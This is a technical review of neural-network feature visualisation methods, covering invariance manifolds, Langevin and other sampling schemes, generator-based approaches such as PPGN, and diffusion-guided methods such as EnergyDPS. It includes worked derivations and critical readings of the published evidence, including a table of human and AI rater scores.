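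For a grid of values of z, training maximises the average of

aᵢ/a* + c log(S₊/S₋).

Here aᵢ/a* is the activation for image i divided by the activation for the best single image. S₊ is the average of exp(similarity/τ) between image i and the images for nearby values of z, and S₋ is the same average for more distant values. The second part therefore makes neighbours on the curve look alike and distant points look different. c sets the weight of this part, and τ sets how strongly the similarities affect it.

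Baroni and colleagues tested the method on simulated cells with known invariances. When z ran around a circle, the network recovered the phases of a complex cell almost perfectly. When z ran along a line, the network covered only half of the phases, because training pushed the two ends of the line apart and they could not meet. When z had two numbers instead of one, the network's output came to depend on neither for a simple cell and on only one for a complex cell. For a cell invariant to both phase and orientation, each number came to control one of them.

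That last result depended on τ. At a high value, the network found only the invariance to phase, and it found the one to orientation when τ was lowered to 0.3. The invariance it had missed was real, so a continuous family has the same weakness as a batch. A researcher should therefore repeat the training with several values of τ and different shapes for z. The method also assumes that the strong images form a connected family. Baroni's group report that the method can approximate a family with breaks in it, but they worked with small greyscale patches, and the produce and the shop front of the "grocery store" neuron differ much more than two phases of a stripe.

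*Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex* (Bashiri, Baroni et al., 2025) uses such families to compare neurons. After learning one neuron's family, the method keeps it fixed except for a shift, rotation, scaling and shear, which are chosen to activate a second neuron as strongly as possible. If the whole family then activates the second neuron, that neuron shares the first one's invariance. This can hold in only one direction, since a simple cell's single patch activates a complex cell, but most of the complex cell's patches fail to activate the simple cell.

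On 36 simulated neurons of six types, this procedure recovered the types correctly. On a network model of 100 neurons from the visual cortex of two macaques, it sorted the neurons into five groups. The two largest matched simple and complex cells, and neurons in one of the smaller groups responded to checkerboard-like textures and kept responding when the textures changed locally. In 2018, Cadena and colleagues had found only simple and complex cells in a model of the same brain area and concluded that other major invariances were unlikely. Six images per neuron were weak evidence for that conclusion, and the later result is evidence against it, though not decisive.

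To check that the families were not specific to one model, Bashiri and colleagues ran them through a second network with a different architecture, trained to predict the same neurons. The families produced on average 89% of the activation that the second network's own families did. Bashiri and colleagues have not shown the images to the monkeys, and acknowledge that errors in separating the recorded signals of neighbouring neurons could explain some of the groups.

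## Sampling by adding noise to gradient ascent

Unlike searches for diverse images, sampling doesn't need a measure of how different two images are. The researcher defines a probability distribution in which strongly activating images are likely, then draws images from it. The variety of the images comes from the distribution, but drawing from it correctly is hard.

### Fixing one unit of a deep belief net

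Sampling is as old as activation maximisation. In the same 2009 report, Erhan and colleagues also drew sample inputs for single units of their deep belief nets, whose hidden units are either 0 or 1. The procedure has three steps:

1. Cut the network off above the chosen unit's layer and fix that unit at 1.
2. Draw random values for the layer below, given the unit's layer. Then redraw the unit's layer, except for the fixed unit, given the layer below. Repeat this many times, which is known as Gibbs sampling.
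3. After every 100 rounds, draw values layer by layer down to the pixels. This gives one image.

Erhan's group showed samples for six second-layer units per dataset. On patches of 12 × 12 pixels, each unit's samples showed roughly one pattern. On MNIST digits, each unit seemed to have one or two modes, and the average of its samples looked like a digit or two digits on top of each other. On patches of 20 × 20 pixels, where gradient ascent also did not converge to a single maximum, the samples had many modes and their average was not meaningful.

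The samples looked like whole digits, while activation maximisation tended to produce parts of digits. Bayes' rule explains the difference. Writing h = 1 for "the unit is on",

p(x | h = 1) = p(h = 1 | x) p(x) / p(h = 1).

Activation maximisation maximises only p(h = 1 | x), whereas the samples also depend on how common each image is. Suppose a unit is on with probability 0.9 for a rare kind of image that makes up 1% of the data, and with probability 0.1 for everything else. Only 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099) ≈ 8% of the samples will show the rare kind, and the rest will show images to which the unit responds weakly.

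The method works only if the network contains a probability model of its inputs. A denoising autoencoder or a classifier computes activations from an image but doesn't define how probable the image is. Erhan and colleagues could not use the method to sample from their autoencoders, or from the belief nets after fine-tuning them on labels. For an ordinary classifier, the researcher has to supply the probability distribution over images.

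### The Langevin update

The usual choice is the Gibbs distribution, with density proportional to exp(U(x)/T), where U(x) = a(x) − λR(x) is the penalised activation and T the temperature. Langevin sampling draws from it by repeating

x ← x + β∇U(x) + √(2βT) ξ,

where β is the step size and ξ contains a fresh random number for every pixel, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. At T = 0 this is gradient ascent.

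To see where the noise size comes from, imagine a great many images following this rule at once, with density p(x). The gradient moves them uphill, which produces a flow of βp∇U per step. The noise has variance 2βT and spreads the images from crowded regions to empty ones, which produces a flow of −βT∇p. The density stops changing when the two flows cancel:

p∇U = T∇p, so ∇ log p = ∇U/T, and p is proportional to exp(U/T).

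Any other amount of noise also gives a distribution, but at a different temperature. *Tomography for Plasma Imaging* (2025) states that, with infinitely small steps and under mild assumptions, the process has the target as its only stationary distribution and approaches it from any starting point as time goes to infinity.

Taking steps of finite size introduces an error. If U = −kz²/2 for a single number z, the exact variance is T/k, but the variance under the update settles at (T/k)/(1 − βk/2). This is 5% too large at βk = 0.1 and twice the correct value at βk = 1, and from βk = 2 upwards the process never settles. Adding a test after each step that sometimes rejects the new image removes the error. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* omits this test and reports reasonable samples even with moderate steps. Its learned prior provides only the gradient of log p, while the test needs the change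 in p itself. With an L2 or total variation penalty, we can calculate U exactly and so can use the test.

### Temperature on the ring unit

For the ring unit, whose activation is 0.9 + 0.1 cos φ, the temperature determines whether the samples show every phase or only the best one. The table gives the spread as the circular standard deviation, √(−2 ln R), where R is the average of cos φ. It also gives the spread for the selective unit, whose activation is 0.1 + 0.1 cos φ.

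| Temperature | Best phase compared with worst | Spread of phases | Average activation, ring unit | Average activation, selective unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times as likely | 140° | 90% of maximum | 52% of maximum |
| 0.1 | 7 times as likely | 73° | 94% of maximum | 72% of maximum |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10⁸ times as likely | 19° | 99% of maximum | 97% of maximum |

At T = 0.1, the samples include all phases and still activate the ring unit strongly. At T = 0.01, most of them lie close to the best phase, so someone looking at the set would wrongly conclude that the unit is selective for phase.

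The two units give samples with the same phases at every temperature, because adding a constant to U leaves the Gibbs distribution unchanged. As with unfinished runs of gradient ascent, the units can be distinguished only by their activations. At T = 0.1, about 44% of the selective unit's samples fall below 80% of its maximum, while none of the ring unit's do. A researcher should therefore choose the temperature based on the activations, and discard samples below a stated floor. The effect of T also depends on the scale of the activation, since multiplying the activation by ten is equivalent to dividing the temperature by ten.

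### Burn-in and moving between facets

A sampler starts from some image, usually noise, and the early images still depend on that start, so the researcher discards them as burn-in. Even after the burn-in, consecutive images are nearly identical. With β = 0.1 and T = 0.1 on the ring, the noise changes the phase by about 8° per step, and the gradient changes it by at most 0.6°. The correlation between two samples takes roughly 100 steps to fall to about a third, so a run of 10,000 steps gives only about as much information as 50 independent samples.

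The ring is an easy case because the activation never drops far between one phase and another. Separate facets are much harder. In the earlier example, the image is a single number z with activation 1 − (z² − 1)². Its two facets are at z = 1 and z = −1, and the activation falls to 0 halfway between them. With β = 0.01, a chain takes on average about 18,000 steps to get from one facet to the other at T = 0.2, and about 2.5 million at T = 0.1. The waiting time grows roughly as exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the drop in activation between the facets. Until a chain crosses, its activation is high and steady, so it looks settled even though it has visited only one facet.

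Raising the temperature would help, but this is difficult with real images because they have so many pixels. Near a maximum where U = −kz²/2 in some direction, the Gibbs distribution gives z a variance of T/k, so U is on average T/2 below its maximum, whatever the value of k. With d such directions, the average shortfall is dT/2. For the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, it would be about 7,500 at T = 0.1, compared with 0.055 on the ring. Keeping it at 1 would require a temperature of about 0.000013, at which the chain would almost never cross a barrier of height 1.

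The activation is higher than this estimate suggests, because many changes to an image don't affect the neuron and lower U only through the prior. But those changes still appear as grain in the picture. A serious weakness of Langevin sampling on pixels is that a single temperature sets both the amount of grain and the chance of reaching another facet.

People who use this method mostly choose very low temperatures. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) samples small images from a classifier with a step size of 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.01. Setting 0.01 = √(2T) gives T = 0.00005. *No MCMC for me* (2020) confirms this figure for several samplers of the period, though it defines temperature as the inverse and so gives 20,000. According to *Learning the Stein Discrepancy for Training and Evaluating Energy-Based Models without Sampling* (2020), practitioners strengthen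 the gradient relative to the noise because the correct sampler can be quite slow.

In *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, Knopov (2026) repeated the 2019 method with 40 steps per round. Over 40 steps, noise of 0.01 moves a pixel by only about 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. The stored samples showed recognisable objects from various classes, but Knopov had trained the network together with its sampler and kept a pool of 10,000 earlier images. The sampler usually continued from one of these images instead of starting afresh, so much of the variety may come from the pool.

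### Langevin Dynamics Activation Maximization

Jiang and colleagues applied Langevin sampling directly to feature visualisation in 2018. They called the method Langevin Dynamics Activation Maximization, or LDAM, and intended it for diagnosing networks, even during training. It works as follows:

1. Start from an image of Gaussian noise, with a velocity v of zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the activation and of each prior. If a prior's gradient is on a very different scale, divide it by its length.
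3. Add the gradients, with a weight for each prior, and then add Gaussian noise of size σ. Call the sum g.
4. Set v ← γv + βg and x ← x + v, where γ is the momentum, the share of the previous movement that carries over.
5. Show each new image, or the running average of recent ones.

The burn-in ends once the activation has passed a threshold and stabilized. The user can adjust the temperature and the weights of the priors while watching the images change.

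One of the priors is the L2 penalty, λ‖x‖²/2. With this prior, the Gibbs distribution for a neuron that computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w, is a Gaussian with mean w/λ and variance T/λ at every pixel. Each sample is the neuron's weights, scaled by 1/λ, plus noise, and averaging many samples removes the noise. Jiang and colleagues therefore suggest checking the method on first-layer neurons, where the result should match the known weights.

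The other prior is a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish real images from generated ones. The sampler runs until the discriminator's score for the current image exceeds 0.9. The program collects such images, retrains the discriminator on an equal mix of generated and real images, and continues sampling.

### The three case studies

On MNIST, Jiang and colleagues sampled images for the ten class neurons of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Without a prior, they got noise. With an L2 prior and sample averaging, light strokes appeared where ink raises the class value and dark strokes where ink lowers it. A stronger discriminator made the images look more like handwritten digits.

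They then compared two versions of the network. One had ordinary weights and an accuracy of 98.7%. The other used weights averaged over the last five of ten training epochs, which raised the accuracy to 99.11%. The ordinary network's image for "4" had a single vertical dark stripe in the centre, while the averaged network's image had many. Jiang and colleagues interpreted these many stripes as several modes and concluded that a more diverse set of images activates the averaged network.

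They reported the same effect for a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. It was clearest for birds, cats and dogs. On ImageNet, they showed images for AlexNet and a ResNet, using a running average of 200 frames. The ResNet's "airplane" image contained many small patterns, while AlexNet's patterns covered larger areas. For the "Shih-Tzu" neuron, a weak discriminator left local detail and a stronger one produced larger structures.

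### What is wrong with the evidence

Nearly all the images used to support the claim about modes are averages of samples. Averaging helps if the chain stays near one mode, but if the chain visits several, the average doesn't show them separately. In the example with facets at z = 1 and z = −1, well-mixed samples average to 0, an image that does not activate the neuron. An averaged image with many stripes might combine several modes with one stripe each, or it might show a single mode with many stripes, just as one picture for the "lemon" neuron contained several lemons. Individual samples, printed with their activations, would distinguish these cases.

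Averaging also makes the comparison with ordinary activation maximisation unfair. Jiang and colleagues found their CIFAR-10 images easier to interpret, but this may be because a running average smooths any noisy picture. They also present birds, deer and dogs in different overall colours as a sign of variety, but those images came from different points during training, so the network itself had changed between them.

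The noise term causes a less visible problem. Because LDAM multiplies the noise by the step size, its standard deviation per step is βσ instead of √(2βT). Without momentum, setting the two equal gives

T = βσ²/2,

if σ is the noise's standard deviation, so smaller steps make the sampler colder. With σ = 1, a step size of 0.1 means T = 0.05 and a spread of about 49° on the ring. Reducing the step size to 0.01 means T = 0.005 and a spread of 13°. A user who takes smaller steps to get more accurate samples would see fewer phases and might attribute this to the neuron. The step sizes that Jiang and colleagues call typical shrink towards zero during the run, which turns the sampler into gradient ascent unless σ grows as well. Momentum changes the temperature too. For small steps it becomes βσ²/(2(1 − γ)), ten times higher at γ = 0.9. The repair is to choose T first and then set σ = √(2T(1 − γ)/β).

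Jiang and colleagues say that their method, unlike restarts, guarantees coverage of the space of activating images, but "without precise time bounds". A run of practical length may therefore still miss parts of that space, as the crossing times for two facets show. The guarantee also assumes a fixed target, and retraining the discriminator changes the target. Dividing a prior's gradient by its length can produce an update rule that no longer follows the gradient of any fixed U. Jiang's group found that raising and lowering the temperature explores thoroughly in practice, but they published no count of distinct images, no activations and no comparison with restarts using the same amount of computing.

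Their results show that the prior can remove variety. A heavily weighted discriminator tended to keep the sampler on one kind of image, so they reduced its weight during exploration. On CIFAR-10, the discriminator made the images more recognisable but made the presence of several modes less apparent.

### The density implied by a classifier

Even a perfect sampler for a class neuron may produce images that are improbable for that class. Let fᵢ(x) be the value for class i before conversion to a probability. Srinivas and Fleuret show that, if all classes are equally likely, exp(fᵢ(x)) divided by a constant can serve as a density p(x | class i), which they call the implicit density model. Langevin sampling on fᵢ with T = 1 and no prior draws exactly from this density. But training an ordinary classifier only determines which class is more probable for a given image, so the density may not reflect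 how probable the image itself is.

Their experiments suggest that this matters. They trained an 18-layer ResNet in four ways on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Score matching pushes the implicit density towards that of the real photographs, anti-score-matching pushes it away, and a gradient penalty discourages steep changes in the class values. They then produced images for the classes by gradient ascent and had an independently trained network classify them.

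| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Synthesised images recognised as the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 73% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16% |

The anti-score-matched network classified photographs somewhat better than the score-matched one, but its synthesised images were far worse. The quality of a network's synthesised images is therefore weak evidence of how well it classifies. The test used gradient ascent without noise, so it examined the modes of the implicit density. Samples might behave differently.

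In a more recent example from Knopov's replication, the network had an accuracy of 92.08% at epoch 85 of one training run, but it gave photographs of house numbers, which it had never trained on, a higher average log-density than photographs of the kind it had trained on. By epoch 105 it gave the house numbers the lower average, though its accuracy had risen only to 92.88%.

For class neurons, sampling with the logarithm of the class probability as the activation partly solves this problem, because it cancels any function added equally to all class values. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this choice for other reasons. The images may then show what suppresses rival classes as well as what supports the chosen one. Srinivas and Fleuret's doubts about such images apply less to a hidden neuron, since later layers use its activation directly.

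### Several chains at once

Parallel tempering is the standard remedy for chains that get stuck. It runs one chain at each of several temperatures and occasionally proposes that neighbouring chains swap images. Hot chains cross barriers easily, and the swaps pass their discoveries down to the cold ones. For temperatures T₁ < T₂ and current images x₁ and x₂, the computer accepts a swap with probability

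min(1, exp[(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)(U(x₂) − U(x₁))]).

If T₁ = 0.1, T₂ = 0.5, U(x₁) = 0.95 and U(x₂) = 0.70, this is exp(−2) ≈ 0.14. *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks* (2026) points out that running the chains together stops helping if neighbouring distributions overlap too little.

Meeting this requirement for images takes many chains. If U is roughly quadratic in all 150,528 directions, neighbouring temperatures can differ by only about 0.4% for half the swaps to succeed, so covering a tenfold range of temperatures takes more than 600 chains. Annealing takes less computation. According to *MCMC* (2025), it starts a chain hot, so that it explores freely, and gradually cools it to concentrate on probable images. But each cooled chain ends in one facet, and how often chains end in each facet depends on the cooling speed as well as on the distribution.

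Stein variational gradient descent, which *Collaborative Score Distillation for Consistent Visual Synthesis* (2023) uses for editing images, replaces the random noise with repulsion. It moves n images together by

xᵢ ← xᵢ + (β/n) Σⱼ [k(xⱼ, xᵢ)∇U(xⱼ) + T∇ⱼk(xⱼ, xᵢ)],

where k is a similarity that is 1 for identical images and falls with distance, and ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to xⱼ. The first part moves each image uphill along gradients it shares with similar images, and the second pushes similar images apart. With one image the second part is zero, and the method is gradient ascent. It resembles a search with a diversity term, except that temperature sets the strength of the repulsion, and it brings back the need to choose a measure of similarity.

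A sampler can also work without a temperature. In *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) estimate how many possible inputs produce each output value by steering the sampler towards values it has rarely visited. In a task with two classes of image, they found that both networks they tested gave very negative outputs to most unrecognisable images. They used the sampler to measure the output distribution, but it could also collect images at every level of activation for visualisation.

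### Work from 2025 and 2026

As of October 2026, no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to visualise a neuron by Langevin, Stein or parallel-chain sampling on pixels. Samplers built on pretrained image models are a separate line of work. Zhu and Cangelosi optimise the image instead of sampling, as does *SALVE*. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* comes closer because it adds noise matched to the schedule of the image-generating network under study. The noise improved some images and degraded others, so the paper makes it an option to turn on or off for each feature. Nothing indicates that the noise was the right size to sample from a stated distribution.

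Researchers in related fields have run into the problems the theory predicts. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sampled texts with extreme readability scores. Strongly biased chains often got stuck in repetitive text, and the paper proposes parallel tempering as a possible solution. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) notes that short Langevin chains bias training most when they fail to reach the model's most probable regions. Knopov cites Bradley and Nakkiran's warning that Langevin sampling from a fixed distribution, without annealing, "won't work in practice".

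In 2024, Koide-Majima and colleagues reconstructed imagined pictures from brain scans with a method they described as Langevin sampling. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues reran the published code in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025). The code took 1,000 ordinary optimisation steps and then only 500 noisy ones, at a temperature of 0.000001 and a step size of at most 0.00016. The noisy steps changed the pixels by an average of 4.89 on a scale from 0 to 255, which was hard to see. Replacing them with 500 more ordinary steps had little effect. Raising the temperature to 1 often damaged the images.

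The same tests would work for a neuron. A researcher can save the image before the noisy phase and compare it with later ones, and plot how quickly the correlation between successive images falls. Shirakawa and colleagues found that this correlation stayed high throughout. A researcher can also start chains from very different images, such as the cluster averages for "grocery store". If the chains that start at the shop front and at the fruit never reach each other's facet, the run is too short to show how the distribution divides between the two. The samples can still show variation within each facet, but the range of facets comes from the starting images.

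## Sampling with a generative model as the image prior

Sampling pixels directly needs a strong prior because unnatural images vastly outnumber natural ones. Suppose that for every photograph-like image that activates a neuron, a million noise patterns activate it just as strongly. If the prior treats all images as equally likely, only about one sample in a million will look like a photograph. L2 and total variation penalties remove some of the noise, but they contain no information about objects or scenes. A generative model contains this information because it has learned from many photographs to produce new, similar images.

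### Gradient ascent on a generator's input code

Deep Generator Network Activation Maximization, or DGN-AM, dates from 2016 and uses a generative model without sampling. As the survey by Nguyen and colleagues explains, it has two stages:

1. Train a generator network G to reconstruct photographs from their fc6 codes, the 4,096 activations in CaffeNet's first fully connected layer.
2. Keep G fixed and start from a random code h. Calculate the neuron's activation for the image G(h), follow the gradient back through both networks to the code, and move h a small step uphill. An L2 penalty keeps the values in the code small.

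Ordinary gradient ascent changes each pixel value separately. In DGN-AM, each step changes the code, and G generates the whole image again from it. The images therefore have more natural colours and a more coherent layout than those made with earlier priors.

But the images vary little. DGN-AM kept producing a close-up of one cardoon plant, much like the nine photographs with the highest activation. The prior probably explains part of this resemblance. If G generates only photograph-like images, maximising the activation over its outputs is almost the same as ranking photographs by activation, and both lead to the same few pictures.

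Maximising two neurons at once can force variety. According to the survey, combining a bird neuron with "apron" and then with "candles" gives two distinct pictures of birds. However, the second neuron shapes part of each picture, so the difference between the pictures is not evidence that the bird neuron has two facets.

### The three terms of Plug and Play Generative Networks

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, replaced the search for a maximum with a sampler. They describe an image x and a class y by the joint model

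p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x),

where p(x) is the image prior and p(y|x) comes from the network under study. For a fixed class c, the images to sample have density p(x|c), which is proportional to p(x) p(c|x). The Langevin update for this density has three terms besides the current image:

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(c|x)/∂x + ε₃ξ.

The ε₁ term makes the image more realistic, the ε₂ term raises the network's probability for the class, and the ε₃ term adds noise. A correct sampler would use the same step size for the first two terms and derive the amount of noise from it. Nguyen's group set all three multipliers by hand because this gave better images, so the images no longer follow p(x|c). If ε₂ is k times ε₁, for example, the update favours images with high p(x) p(c|x)ᵏ.

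Nobody knows p(x) for photographs, but the update needs only the gradient of its logarithm. A denoising autoencoder can estimate this gradient. It is a network that learns to restore photographs after the researcher has added Gaussian noise with variance σ². If R(x) is the restored version of x, then

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ².

For example, suppose each "image" is a single number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 2, the true gradient is −2. The best possible denoiser returns x/(1 + σ²). With σ² = 0.01 it returns 1.98, and the formula gives about −1.98. With σ² = 1 it returns 1, and the formula gives −1, half the correct value. The training noise should therefore be small, but a denoiser trained with little noise learns nothing about images far from any photograph.

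Nguyen and his co-authors tried several versions and compared by eye how quickly each chain moved from one kind of image to another (called "mixing").

| Version | What the chain changes | Source of the realism term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Pixels | Denoiser for images | Images blur and change only slightly in hundreds of steps |
| DGN-AM, rerun for comparison | Code | None | Same image after many steps |
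| PPGN-h | Code | Denoiser for codes | Similar to DGN-AM |
| Joint PPGN-h | Code | Generator and encoder, trained with noise | Fastest mixing |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Code | Generator and encoder, trained without noise | Best images, slightly slower mixing |

In the last two versions, the generator turns the code into an image, and the encoder, which is the lower part of AlexNet, turns that image back into a code. The difference between the new code and the old one provides the realism term.

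### Where the variety came from

The noiseless version, with ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷, produced the main results. Typical values in the code are around 10, and adding 10⁻¹⁷ doesn't change them even in double-precision arithmetic. So this version is hardly a sampler, and the variety in its images must come from something other than the noise.

The group's tests suggest that the diversity comes from the realism term. For the class "planetarium", the chain did not move between kinds of image when ε₁ was zero, moved from one planetarium to another when ε₁ was small, and wandered among generic images mostly unrelated to the class when ε₁ was large. More noise often made the images worse and did not necessarily speed up the mixing. This weakens the same paper's explanation that activation maximisation lacks diversity because it lacks noise.

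The choice of activation may also have helped. The gradient of log p(c|x) shrinks to zero as the probability approaches 1, so near that point the realism term can change the image freely. A raw activation has no such ceiling, so its gradient keeps pushing the image towards higher activation. The search that Ding's group used for mouse neurons has a similar effect to log p(c|x), because raising the activation above 85% of the best response does not improve an image's score.

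To show the diversity for "volcano", Nguyen and colleagues ran ten chains of 200 steps, discarded images with a class probability below 0.97, and picked 400 of the rest at random. The pictures show dormant and erupting volcanoes, one peak or two, forests and glaciers, and skies from midday to night. They also measured structural similarity between images of the same class, where a lower value means more variety. It averaged 0.23 for the synthesised images and 0.10 for real photographs. In 171 of the 1,000 classes, the synthesised images varied no more than photographs in the least varied class. They gave no figure for DGN-AM, so the improvement over that method was judged only by looking at the images.

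For hidden neurons, the method produced images that a person might not have thought to look for. One neuron in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer was already known as a face detector. The images generated for it included human faces from several angles, dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows look like eye sockets. If photographs of such houses also activate the neuron, the method has found a facet that the label "face detector" leaves out.

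These images were filtered by the neuron's softmax probability, which measures how far it exceeds the other channels at the same position, rather than by its activation. With 256 channels, a neuron at 10 passes the 0.97 threshold if all the others are at 0, but a neuron at 50 fails if another channel is at 48. The filter can therefore discard images that activate the neuron very strongly, so it is worth printing the activation too.

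### Diffusion models and optimised prompts

A diffusion model extends the denoising autoencoder to a range of noise levels, from slight noise to almost pure noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps, usually adding a little fresh noise at each one. The early steps determine the overall content, and the later ones add detail. Each image starts from new noise, so there is no need to wait for a chain to move from one facet to another.

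Two methods from 2025, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, steer a text-to-image diffusion model through its prompt. In the description by Zhou and colleagues, they look for the prompt c whose images have the highest average activation:

c* = argmax E[s(x)], with x drawn from p(x|c),

where s(x) is the activation as a single number. DEXTER chooses actual words. The version of DiffExplainer that Zhou's group ran instead optimises five vectors that take the place of words after "photo of" and need not correspond to any word.

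Once the search has found a prompt, the researcher can generate any number of different images from it by changing the starting noise. But the search favours narrow prompts. If one facet has an activation of 10 and another 8, a prompt that produces only the stronger facet averages 10, while a prompt that produces both equally often averages 9. The images then leave out the weaker facet, even though the diffusion model can draw it.

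Zhou and colleagues raise a different objection, that prompts cannot express every visual feature. Many features in the middle of a network respond to patterns that have no name, so there may be no prompt that produces the right images. They tested DEXTER on a DINOv3 feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes. DEXTER's best image reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. However, Zhou and colleagues tested only one feature and were proposing a rival method.

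The objection is weaker for DiffExplainer, whose prompt vectors are not limited to words. On the wing-like feature it reached 16.5, more than any other method in the comparison. Zhou's group still consider its images a poor explanation because they often show something different from the top photographs. But if an unfamiliar picture activates the feature as strongly as those photographs do, it may show a facet that they miss or contain a fine pattern that a person cannot see. Covering parts of the picture and measuring the activation again would help to tell which.

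### The distribution that EnergyDPS samples

In May 2026, Zhou's group proposed doing without the prompt. Their method, EnergyDPS, short for energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling, aims to sample from

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z,

where p is the distribution of natural images, approximated by a diffusion model, and Z makes the total probability 1. The guidance strength β sets how much the activation counts. At β = 0 the samples are ordinary images from the diffusion model.

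This is a Gibbs distribution in which β multiplies only the activation, so lowering β leaves the images as natural as before. In Langevin sampling on pixels with a simple penalty, the temperature divides both the activation and the penalty, so a temperature high enough to reach other facets also makes the images grainy.

Among all distributions with a given average activation m, q_β is the closest to p in Kullback-Leibler divergence. To prove this, choose β so that the average activation under q_β is exactly m, and let q be any other distribution whose average is at least m. Because log(q_β/p) = βs − log Z, averaging log(q/p) over images from q gives

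KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β E_q[s] − log Z.

For q_β itself, the same calculation gives βm − log Z. Subtracting it leaves

KL(q‖p) − KL(q_β‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β(E_q[s] − m).

Neither term on the right can be negative, and the first is zero only if q and q_β are the same. Every other distribution is therefore further from natural images.

The equation also applies to prompts. If no prompt produces q_β, even the best prompt gives images further from p than necessary, by at least KL(q‖q_β). The proof doesn't show how large this gap is for any real feature. It does show that q_β can match the average activation of a set of photographs above a cut-off while departing less from natural images. Zhou and colleagues measured this departure on a scale from 0 to 1 in a two-dimensional simulation with four clusters of points. At the highest activation level they tried, it was 0.62 for the cut-off and 0.51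 for q_β.

However, being closest to natural images doesn't guarantee covering every facet. The condition applies only to the average activation, so some samples may not activate the neuron at all. The researcher still needs to set a minimum activation for each image, as in searches for diverse images.

### The guided denoising step

EnergyDPS uses an existing diffusion model without retraining it. At each noise level i, it does the following:

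1. Take the current noisy image xᵢ and let the diffusion model estimate the clean image behind it, x̂₀.
2. Make the ordinary denoising step, which mixes xᵢ with x̂₀ and adds fresh noise.
3. Run x̂₀ through the network under study and calculate s(x̂₀). The network learned from clean images, so its activation on a noisy one would mean little.
4. Calculate how s(x̂₀) changes with each pixel of xᵢ, working back through both the network and the diffusion model, and add ζᵢβ ∂s(x̂₀)/∂xᵢ to the new image. The number ζᵢ is a step size.

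Zhou's group prove that an ideal version of this procedure samples exactly from q_β. For every noisy image, the ideal version requires the average of exp(βs) over all the clean images that could have produced it. This average is impractical to calculate, so EnergyDPS uses the activation of the single estimate x̂₀ instead. Early in the process, x̂₀ is a blurred average of many possible images. A neuron that responds to both red peppers and green peppers may respond only weakly to a blend of the two, so the guidance can be misleading while the image's overall content is still being determined. The facets therefore appear in only approximately the proportions they have under q_β.

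In the DINOv3 experiments, the method switches off the guidance whenever the activation exceeds a preset cap, to avoid pushing every image to the extreme. Each feature has an activation at each of 16 × 16 positions, and s combines these by adding 0.3 times the maximum to 0.7 times the average over all positions, with negative activations counted as zero. A feature at 20 in one position and 0 elsewhere scores about 6, while a feature at 8 everywhere scores 8. This rule favours pictures in which a pattern fills the frame over pictures with one strong example of it.

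### Human ratings on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues compared three methods on 100 features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, trained on a convolutional version of DINOv3. MACO was the activation maximisation method. They tuned all three to reach activations similar to those of the top four photographs.

Four people and two AI models saw sets of four images without knowing which method had produced them. For each set, they described the shared concept and scored its clarity from 1 to 4. The published human averages are 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. The appendix gives each rater's average.

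| Rater | EnergyDPS | MACO | DiffExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.90 | 2.77 | 1.77 |
| Human 2 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Human 3 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| Human 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

The published human averages match those of the first three raters only. Averaging all four gives 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer, which reverses the order of MACO and DiffExplainer. EnergyDPS still comes first for every rater, but without the third rater its average lead over MACO shrinks from 0.86 to 0.30.

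It is also unclear how the MACO images were made. The appendix expands the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describes a pixel search that keeps the image stable under simple transformations. The published method is magnitude-constrained optimisation, which works differently. The experiments leave out VITAL, the newer single-image method by Görgün's group, so they don't show whether EnergyDPS images are clearer than the best available optimised images.

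Zhou's group also measured agreement among the raters by using CLIP to compare their descriptions numerically, giving more weight to descriptions with higher clarity scores. EnergyDPS had the lowest variance, at 0.25, compared with 0.26 for DiffExplainer and 0.29 for MACO. But this measure rewards shared meaning, so it does not measure diversity. The AI raters were told to look for what the four images have in common and to ignore details specific to one image. Four nearly identical pictures could score perfectly, while a set that correctly showed two unrelated facets would score badly. The study is therefore evidence that people can interpret the images, but it provides little evidence about coverage.

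### Polysemantic neurons, activation levels and cost

The same problem affects a smaller test of individual neurons. GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS images for 100 random neurons and 100 random transcoder features on the same scale. The neurons averaged 2.24 and the features 2.90, and 28% of the neurons scored above 2.5, compared with 74% of the features. Zhou's group conclude that features are better to study because many neurons mix several concepts. This may be right, but a good set of images for a polysemantic neuron should get a low score, since the images share no single concept. Sorting such a neuron's images into groups and rating each group separately would be more useful.

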